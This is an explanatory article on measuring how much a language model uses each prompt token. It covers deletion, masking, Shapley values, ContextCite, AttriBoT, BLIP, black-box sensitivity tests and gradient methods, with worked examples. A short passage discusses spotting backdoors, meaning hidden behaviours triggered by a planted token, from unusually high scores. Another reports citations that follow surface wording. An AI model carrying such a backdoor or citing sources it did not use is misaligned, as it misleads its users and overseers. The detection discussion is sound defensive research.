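# Measuring how much a language model uses each token of its prompt, and what the scores can detect

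## What it means for a model to use part of its prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes an answer by choosing one piece, adding it to the text, and repeating. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing: instructions, a question, and often documents the answer should be based on (the source text).

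An answer rarely depends on all of this equally. An importance score is a number describing how much one part of the prompt mattered to a specified output of the model. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute these scores, which also go by the names attribution and saliency. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from a definition common in earlier work, that part of the input influences a model if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. "Affect what the model generates" can mean several things, which are easier to explain after following one prompt through a model.

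### From prompt to probabilities

In the prompt "Germany's capital city is Berlin. The capital of Germany is", the first sentence is the source text and the unfinished second sentence is the question. A good model continues with "Berlin".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Short common words usually stay whole, but longer words may be split. For example, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows "empowers" split into "em" and "powers". The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers set during training, and adds information about the token's position.

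A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head computes three new lists from the current one, called the query, the key and the value. To update the final "is", the head compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the similarities into shares that sum to one, called attention weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, then a small network processes each position separately, and the results go to the next layer. After a few layers, the list at the "Berlin" position also contains information from "Germany" and "capital", which is one reason attention weights can mislead as importance scores.

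Only the list at the last position feeds the prediction directly. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the model multiplies that list by a matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

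Most importance scores use the logarithm of the probability:

log-probability of t = log p(t)

A token's log probability is zero if its probability is 1 and negative otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability.

A gradient is the rate at which some output number f changes as one nudges a token's embedding x:

gradient = ∂f/∂x

The embedding x is a list of numbers, so the gradient is also a list, with one rate for each number. A method has to reduce that list to a single score.

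KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two distributions, weighted by P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical.

### Choosing what to explain

An importance score explains a single number, but a model outputs a probability distribution at every step. Someone therefore has to choose which number to explain, and this number is called the target quantity.

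The narrowest choice is the logit or log-probability of one output token, such as "Berlin". *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) points out that the right answer can lose probability while its logit stays the same, because a competitor's logit has risen.

For longer answers, one can fix the whole response and compute the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the response's probability given the full prompt by its probability when that one token could have been anything, then taking the log.

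Both choices score only the continuation that appeared. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, object that many other continuations may be plausible, so they use the KL divergence between predictions with a long and a shortened context. They acknowledge that a measure based on the generated token may work better for text the model generated.

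The last option is to explain why the model gives one answer rather than another, such as "Berlin" rather than "Munich". The target is then the difference between the two answers' logits, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives these invented next-token probabilities for the Germany prompt, and a tester then deletes one token at a time.

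| Prompt | "Berlin" | "Munich" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Without "Berlin" in the source text | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Without the final "is" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

If the target is the log-probability of "Berlin", the final "is" scores 1.10 nats and the source's "Berlin" scores 0.41. If the target is "Berlin" against "Munich", "Berlin" scores 2.71 and "is" scores 0.41. KL divergence from the complete prompt, with all other tokens grouped as one, gives the same ranking as the first target, at 0.83 for "is" and 0.25 for "Berlin". All three calculations are correct. The rankings differ because deleting "is" mostly shifts probability to words that would repair the grammar, which strongly affects whether a city name comes next but has little effect on which city.

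Real models show the same pattern. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Gradient-based scores for "barking" alone are usually highest for the token just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". When they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" stood out.

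A practical drawback of contrasts is that somebody must supply the alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain benchmark failures by contrasting the first wrong token with one that would have led back toward a correct answer. Under their strict criteria, they found a usable pair for 40.7% of failures on a set of mathematics problems, but only 17.0% on a benchmark of long agent tasks.

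### Unit, sign and aggregation

The unit scored can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. In a prompt of ten thousand tokens, single tokens are often too fine a unit to be useful. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores paragraphs or sentences first and breaks only the interesting ones into phrases and words. A sentence's score is not, in general, the sum of its tokens' scores. If a passage names Berlin twice, deleting either mention may change almost nothing, while deleting both changes a lot. Some methods make the scores add up by construction. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks all the chosen tokens at once, measures the change in the response's log-probability, and divides that change among the tokens so that their scores sum to it exactly. A sentence's score is then the sum of its tokens'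 shares of the joint change, which can differ from the effect of deleting that sentence alone.

A score may also have a sign, positive for tokens that support the output and negative for those that oppose it. Kukreja and colleagues showed how much the sign matters by placing different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recording the change in the logit of "Berlin".

| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
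|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A score that keeps only the size of the change would rank the false sentence about Munich second, above the helpful one about Paris. Several common measures discard the sign, including KL divergence and the length of a gradient.

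When an answer has many tokens, the scores for each token must be combined. Summing log-probabilities over the answer ranks the prompt tokens in the same order as averaging them, because averaging only divides by the answer's length. The choice matters when someone compares answers of different lengths or sets a threshold. Summing signed scores lets a prompt token's support for one output token cancel its opposition to another, which summing absolute values prevents.

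Holding the response fixed can also understate how much the model used the source text. If an answer reads "The capital is Berlin. Berlin lies on the Spree", the model can predict the second "Berlin" from the first, so the source text will seem to matter less there. And if the answer is fifty tokens long, the one token that states the fact may contribute only a small part of the total score.

### Use, relevance, plausibility and correctness

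All of these scores are meant to measure use, which means whether the output depended on the token. Some related claims do not follow from use, though it is easy to infer them.

A model can use a token that is irrelevant to the question. The sentences about computers in the table contain no information about Germany, but they still lowered the logit of "Berlin". *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a more general effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models: any token that appears in the context, even one drawn at random, becomes more likely as the next token. When the word "Promotion" was placed before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside, the models gave "Promotion" a higher probability than they otherwise would. Such distracting tokens typically start at a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the context can multiply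 that by 10 to 100. This rarely changes the answer, but a sufficiently sensitive importance score will correctly register it.

Conversely, a passage can be relevant, and even contain the answer, without the model having used it, because the model can produce the answer from knowledge stored in its weights, called parametric knowledge. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also use Germany's capital as their example. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that fact may have taken the answer from the document, or may have produced it from its weights and cited a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. They therefore consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

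Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how weakly a citation can depend on its source. In one example, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about him. They then took four words from that answer, added them to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt. Citations moved to the passage with the added words for between 9.1% and 14.8% of cited claims across three question sets built on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set built on web pages.

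This result is strong evidence that some citations follow surface wording. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the test never removes the original passage. Whether the model "used" the cartoon passage depends on which output token is being measured, so the target quantity has to be explicit. The four planted words plainly mattered to the citation marker but apparently not to the name "Heath Ledger".

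*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues got different results from automated tests and from people. In the automated tests, scores based on log-probability held up best across different ways of measuring the output. But when 88 machine learning practitioners were shown explanations, significantly more of them judged that scores based on the similarity between output texts better explained how the model had produced its summary. The participants could not see inside the model, so their preference measures plausibility. Faithfulness cannot be measured directly to settle the disagreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers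 assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and calls this an open validation problem.

Whether a model uses a relevant part of its prompt is separate from whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a source that says "The capital of Germany is Munich". If it answers "Munich" because of that sentence, it has used a relevant source but given a wrong answer. If it answers "Berlin" without using the sentence, the answer is correct but unfaithful to the source.

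### Three proposed uses

Much of the literature uses the word hallucination for both of those last failures. *HAD* (2025) applies it to output that appears credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the provided context, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two as separate types. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) criticizes researchers for also applying the term to faulty reasoning and mere uncertainty, often without defining it. Importance scores are relevant to the narrower sense, a fluent statement that the source text does not support. The source's tokens might be expected to score low when the model writes such a statement, and a detector could look for that. But they may also score low when the model writes a true and well-supported statement, because it can rely on parametric knowledge instead of the source.

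A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If the trigger is a word or short phrase, it should control the output almost by itself. A single token with an unusually high score would then be a reason to suspect a backdoor.

A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model towards high scores. It commonly gives one number for an entire response, and importance scores can divide that number among the tokens or help check which words it depends on. Developers might also include importance scores in the reward itself, to favour answers that depend on the source text. Khan and Bhuyan's results give some reason to do this, because three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers misplaced their citations about as often as the model they started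 from, and one did slightly worse.

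## Importance as the effect of removing a token

The most direct way to test whether a model used a token is to take the token out and see how the output changes. The leave-one-out score does this while holding the response fixed:

leave-one-out score = log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the token)

The formula works the same way for a sentence or a paragraph.

The model does not need to generate new text to compute the score, because a single forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt and the finished response together) gives the probability of every response token. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, count one pass for the complete prompt plus one for each part removed, so scoring every sentence in a 100-sentence prompt takes 101 passes.

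The formula does not specify what the model should read where the token used to be, and different choices give different scores.

### What goes in the token's place

Suppose a tester wants to remove "Berlin" from the source text in the prompt "Germany's capital city is Berlin. The capital of Germany is".

| Operation | What the model reads | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Germany's capital city is. The capital of Germany is | Later tokens shift by one position, and the first sentence is incomplete |
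| Masking | Germany's capital city is ___. The capital of Germany is | Positions stay the same, but the model may have rarely seen such a blank in training |
| Replacement | Germany's capital city is Munich. The capital of Germany is | The text is natural but now supports another answer |
| Truncation | . The capital of Germany is | Everything before "Berlin" disappears too |
| Averaging | Every possible token in turn, weighted by how well it fits | "Berlin" is itself one of the tokens that fit |

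Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. The score for the sentence about Charlie then includes the effect of a claim that wasn't in the original text, that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

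A replacement score compares the original token with its replacement. In the experiment by Kukreja and colleagues described earlier, a true sentence about Berlin raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8 and a false one about Munich lowered it by 2.6. Deleting the true sentence would therefore give a score of 4.8, while replacing it with the false one would give 7.4. ReAgent, a method that Shilpika and colleagues describe, depends less on any single replacement because it repeatedly swaps in plausible alternatives and combines the resulting drops. Its scores still depend on how many swaps the user asks for and how much of the prompt each swap changes.

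Truncation has the advantage that the shortened prompts resemble text from the model's training. Cífka and Liutkus point out that developers usually train large models on documents joined end to end and cut into chunks of fixed length, so the training data includes many texts that begin in the middle of a document. Their method starts with only the last token visible and extends the visible text leftward one token at a time. It scores each token by how much closer it brings the prediction to the full-context one, so a token gets credit only for what the text after it had not already supplied.

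### Leaving the token's identity open

The score that Shilpika and colleagues proposed in May 2026 keeps the token's position but treats its content as unknown. Let x be the actual token, and let "before" and "after" be the parts of the prompt on either side of it. The score is

score(x) = log [ P(response | before, x, after) / P(response | before, ?, after) ]

The numerator takes one forward pass. The denominator is an average over every token t that could fill the gap:

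P(response | before, ?, after) = Σ P(response | before, t, after) × P(t | before, after)

To get the first factor, one puts t in the gap and runs the model. The second factor is harder, because it is the probability of a token given the text on both sides, and a language model predicts only from left to right. Bayes' rule turns it into quantities the model does supply:

P(t | before, after) = P(t | before) × P(after | before, t) / Σ P(u | before) × P(after | before, u)

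The sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary. A token fits the gap well if the model would have predicted it there and it makes the following text likely. All the factors on the right are next-token probabilities or products of them, so the score can be computed without access to the model's internals.

This score can differ greatly from the deletion score. Suppose the rest of the Germany prompt gives "Berlin" a 95% chance of filling the gap, and the model answers "Berlin" with probability 0.90 when the gap contains "Berlin" and 0.50 on average when it contains something else. The denominator is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88, and the score is ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02 nats. In the invented example from the previous section, deleting the same token gave a score of 0.41. The averaged score is tiny because the rest of the prompt makes "Berlin" easy to predict. It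 measures what the token adds to what the rest of the prompt implies, so an essential but predictable word can score close to zero.

The results fit this interpretation. In most of the models Shilpika and colleagues examined, tokens that scored near zero usually had few plausible replacements. The exceptions were mainly in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where some tokens were hard to guess but made no difference to the response.

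A negative score means the response is less likely with the actual token than with the average plausible one. In one case, the prompt labelled its text "Passage" and then asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct split the label into two tokens, and the second, "age", scored below zero. The model's response was a jumble that repeated "1997". The token it preferred in that position was "entence", and when the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the response began "The answer is 1997". Even the non-word "Passentence" gave the improved response. Replacing the token that the score identified changed the output, which is better evidence for the score than a plausible-looking highlight.

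In their wider evaluation, Shilpika and colleagues computed scores for eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. They compared their score with five other methods on six of the models. They used four measures, including deletion curves, which track how fast the response's probability falls as the top-scoring tokens are removed. They report that their score was better or close in most cases. However, seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking of the methods, and the measures rely on altering the prompt.

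The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring each prompt token requires about one forward pass per vocabulary token, or around 50,000 passes for GPT-2. The researchers suggest summing over only the most probable tokens, but leave that to future work.

### When a fact appears twice

All of these operations can also give misleading scores when pieces of the prompt interact. Suppose a fact appears twice in the source text, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if at least one copy remains and 0.1 if neither does. Deleting either copy alone leaves this probability at 0.9, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, even though deleting both copies lowers the log-probability by ln 9, or 2.20 nats.

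Suppose instead that the answer requires combining two different facts. Its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either fact lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.20 nats, so the two scores sum to 4.39, twice the effect of deleting both.

| | Either piece is enough | Both pieces are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both pieces | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one piece | 0.9 | 0.1 |
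| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 2.20 |
| Effect of removing both | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Truncation from the left gives yet another set of scores. If the target is the log-probability of the answer, the later copy of a repeated fact gets the full 2.20 and the earlier copy gets zero. When the answer needs both facts, the earlier one gets all the credit, because the later one has no effect on the log-probability until the earlier one is added. In both cases the credit depends on the order in which the pieces enter the prompt.

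The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. Let v(S) be the log-probability of the response when only the pieces in the set S remain in the prompt. With n pieces in total, the value of piece i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. The second is the gain from adding i to S.

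Two pieces can be added in two orders. If either copy is enough, a copy adds 2.20 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 1.10. If both facts are needed, a fact adds nothing when it comes first and 2.20 when it comes second, which also averages 1.10. In both cases the two values sum to the joint effect, unlike leave-one-out scores.

However, the equal scores don't show the difference that matters most to someone editing the prompt. In one case they can safely delete either piece, and in the other deleting either piece ruins the answer. A single score per piece can't represent both this difference and a fair share of the total. Computing exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ possible subsets.

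### Necessary text and sufficient text

A leave-one-out score shows whether a piece of text was necessary, given the rest of the prompt. A separate test is whether the piece is sufficient, meaning the model would give the same answer from that piece alone. Each copy of a repeated fact is sufficient but unnecessary, because the model can use the other copy. If an answer needs two different facts, both are necessary and neither is enough alone.

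*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that searches for sufficient text, meaning a short set of sentences from which the same model gives the same or an equivalent answer. Provenance is a database term for the data a result came from. In one motivating case, journalists extract officers' names from police records and must check each name against a document that can run to 35 pages.

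They call such a set minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller set within it reproduces the answer. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer only from the full text, from sentences 1 to 3, or from sentence 1 alone. Sentences 1 to 3 form a minimal set because dropping any one of them changes the answer, but the set is not strictly minimal because sentence 1 is enough. The two definitions can differ only if adding sentences to a set that reproduces the answer sometimes changes the answer. In tests with three models, randomly chosen larger sets that contained a minimal one reproduced the answer between 88% and 94% of the time on average, so added sentences did sometimes change the answer, but not often.

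BLIP searches in two phases:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the number needed.
2. It then deletes sentences from the surviving text, working backward from the end. After each success it tries a batch twice as large, and after a failure it returns to single sentences. It repeats the whole process until no further sentence can go.

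With GPT-4o mini, the final sets averaged between 2.8% and 11.3% of the original text across five collections of questions. Finding a set cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. Removing sentences one by one from the full text cost over 100 times as much on a collection with documents of about 9,000 tokens. Asking a model to list its own sources was less reliable. The sentences GPT-4o listed were enough to reproduce the answer in only 65% to 79% of cases, whereas BLIP's sentences are always enough because the system checks them before returning them.

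Minimal sets distinguish the two cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. A fact stated twice gives two minimal sets with one copy in each, while an answer that needs two facts gives a single set containing both. BLIP can search for several sets but is not guaranteed to find them all.

Part of a prompt can be enough to reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5, where the number 3 alone gives the same result. In another example, the question asks when a paper was published, and the minimal set comes from that paper's reference list, which includes a different paper from the same year. A similar problem arises when the model already knows the answer from training. If it knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, almost any sentence will be "sufficient" for that answer.

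### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Leave-one-out scores always start from the full prompt, and so never reveal what happens when several pieces are missing. Trying every combination is impossible for long prompts. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tries a small random sample of combinations and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. Split the source text into pieces, usually sentences.
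2. Make a set of shortened versions, often 32, by keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal chance.
3. Run the model once on each version to get the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds as a constant plus a weight for every sentence that remains. The weights are the importance scores.

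With 100 sentences and only 32 measurements, ordinary regression could fit the data in endless ways. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes

Σ (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ × Σ |weight|

The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero, with λ controlling how strongly. This works well if only a few sentences matter. The number of versions needed then grows roughly with the number of relevant sentences times the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so long prompts need only slightly more versions than short ones.

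Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on news summaries and question answering. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement in the response by a factor of at least two, and they usually found only a handful. Because they deleted one sentence at a time, the count misses sentences whose facts are repeated elsewhere in the text.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two random versions of the text were enough to find two sentences that accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula describes this case correctly.

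The linear datamodeling score is a more general test of such scores. A tester makes new versions of the prompt by removing sentences at random. For each version, the tester adds up the importance scores of the remaining sentences to get a prediction, then runs the model to get the actual probability of the response. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the predictions put the versions in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

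A high linear datamodeling score shows that the importance scores order the versions fairly well, but not that the pieces act independently. In the redundancy example, if the fit includes all four combinations of the two copies equally often, with a negligible penalty, each copy gets a weight of 2.20 on the log-odds scale. As probabilities, the formula's predictions are 0.25 with neither copy, 0.75 with one, and 0.96 with both, while the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The formula wrongly predicts that adding the second copy helps, yet the linear datamodeling score over the four versions is 0.82. The weights and the linear datamodeling score are the same when both facts are needed.

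Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking it on a few random versions of the prompt that were held back. They also tested ContextCite on single words, using a reading benchmark. It still matched or beat the alternatives, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Most of the encouraging results for ContextCite are about sentences, so they may not hold for individual tokens.

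A related method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting the same kind of formula with unequal weights on the versions. For a version that keeps k of d pieces, the weight is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces from d. A single version with almost all or almost none of the pieces gets far more weight than one with half of them. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the response's probability more than deleting the other method's top sentences, especially when they allowed few forward passes. ContextCite is therefore better at finding influential sentences with few passes, but this doesn't make its weights better estimates of Shapley values, which they are not meant to be.

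### Making removal cheaper

Liu and colleagues instead keep the leave-one-out score as the goal. Their method, AttriBoT, approximates it with several shortcuts that users can combine.

One shortcut is to reuse earlier computation. Information flows only forward through the text, so deleting sentence 60 does not change the keys and values the model computed for sentences 1 to 59. Storing them avoids about half of the computation on average. In practice, this made the calculation about 1.6 times faster, with only tiny rounding differences in the scores.

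Another approach is to search by paragraph. AttriBoT deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps those with the largest effects, and scores individual sentences only within them. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. The search could still fail if, as in the redundancy example, the prompt contains two copies of a fact. If the copies are in different paragraphs, deleting only one of the paragraphs has no effect, and AttriBoT may discard both.

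Computing the scores with a smaller model saves the most computation. The large model writes the response, and a smaller one from the same family computes how much each deletion changes that response's probability. On HotpotQA, the scores from a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. AttriBoT can also use the small model only to discard unpromising sentences, then score the rest with the large one. Keeping the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest retained 85% of the sentences with unusually large scores under the large model.

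Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. However, the correlations are averages, and a stand-in could mislead in the cases that matter most. A large model may have learned a fact in training that a small one can get only from the prompt, in which case deleting the fact would affect only the small model. Liu and colleagues also judged AttriBoT mainly by how well it recovers the large model's leave-one-out scores, so its accuracy doesn't show whether those scores handle repeated facts properly.

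The next table compares the computation needed for an invented prompt of 2,000 tokens, with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. It leaves out savings from reusing stored computations or using smaller models.

| Method | What it scores | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 sentences | 101 |
| Leave-one-out | 2,000 tokens | 2,001 |
| Leave-one-out by paragraph, then within the top two | 20 sentences | 32 |
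| ContextCite | 100 sentences | 32 |
| Truncation from the left | 2,000 tokens | about 2,000 |
| Probabilistic attribution with a 50,000-token vocabulary | 1 token | about 50,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 100 sentences | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

### When only the model's answers are visible

Except for BLIP, which compares answers, these methods need the probability of a fixed response, but some commercial models return only text. Their answers also vary from run to run, so a different answer after changing a word may be due to chance.

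Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. For each word in the prompt, the method finds a few close substitutes, which in their experiments were synonyms suggested by GPT-4. It collects many answers to the original prompt and many to each altered prompt, with 40 of each as the default in their code. A separate embedding model converts every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. The method then computes the energy distance between the two groups:

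energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an original and an altered answer) − (average distance between two original answers) − (average distance between two altered answers)

If the substitution makes no difference, answers from different groups are about as far apart as answers from the same group, and the result is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the method shuffles the answers between the groups, usually 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. The method then averages the distances and the p-values over all the substitutes for a word. An average of p-values is not a valid p-value, so the averaged p-value is only a rough guide to significance.

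Generating so many answers takes a lot of compute. A prompt with 50 different words and three substitutes for each would need 6,040 answers, even if the method generated only one set of answers to the original prompt. Each generated token takes a forward pass, so if every answer reached the experiments' 256-token limit, the total would be about 1.5 million passes, although most of them can reuse stored computations.

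There is also little evidence about how accurate the scores are. On a medical prompt, the word rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two of the seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in what the models are sensitive to. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilized as they collected more answers, which suggests that sampling noise alone does not explain the disagreement. But they had no prompts for which the important words were already known, so the comparison cannot show that either ranking is right.

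The method measures the effect of replacing a word with a synonym, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If a patient's notes mention "dyspnea" and the substitute is "breathlessness", the model still receives the same medical fact, so the word may score near zero even if deleting it would change the diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues define their target as the effect of an arbitrarily small change to a word, and they use synonyms because text allows no smaller change.

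## Importance as sensitivity to small changes

Computing leave-one-out scores takes a separate run of the model for every token tested. Gradient scores avoid this by measuring how fast the target quantity changes when a token's embedding moves slightly. The software runs the model forward once, then works back through the layers with the chain rule. This backward pass gives the gradient for every prompt token at once, so a 2,000-token prompt takes two passes instead of 2,001. The method needs access to the model's weights, which rules out models that return only text. It also measures the effect of a change that doesn't occur in use, because a slightly moved embedding is usually not the embedding of any token.

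### Gradient norm and gradient times input

Let x be the embedding of one prompt token, with numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and let f be the target quantity. The simplest score is the length of the gradient:

gradient norm = √( Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)² )

This is the fastest rate at which f can change as the embedding moves. Taking the length discards the sign.

The other common score multiplies each number in the embedding by its rate and adds up the results:

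gradient times input = Σ xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

Multiplying the gradient by a token's embedding estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Another reference point can replace the zero vector. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a "null" embedding. This estimates how a reward model's score would change if the null token replaced that token. One backward pass is enough for the whole response.

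Some researchers instead take the norm of the vector of products xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ, which removes the sign. The choice of measure can change a token's score substantially. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 3 and −1, and the gradient is 0.2 and 0.5. The gradient norm is 0.54. Gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, because the two products nearly cancel, but the norm of the vector of products is 0.78.

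### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores can be zero for an input that clearly mattered. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input. This is called saturation, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with this function.

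A language model saturates in at least one obvious place, the softmax. The gradient of a token's log-probability works out as

∂ log p(t)/∂x = (1 − p(t)) × [ ∂z(t)/∂x − average of ∂z(v)/∂x over the other tokens v ]

where the average weights each token by its probability. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.999, the factor in front is 0.001. Every prompt token's score shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking for that one output token survives. The damage comes when someone adds up scores over a long answer, because the tokens the model was surest of then count for almost nothing. Saturation deeper in the network is worse, since it can flatten the gradient for one prompt token and not for another, which does change the ranking.

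Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in f.

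The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the value of f at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a comparison of scoring methods for text classifiers, tried both 100 and 1,000.

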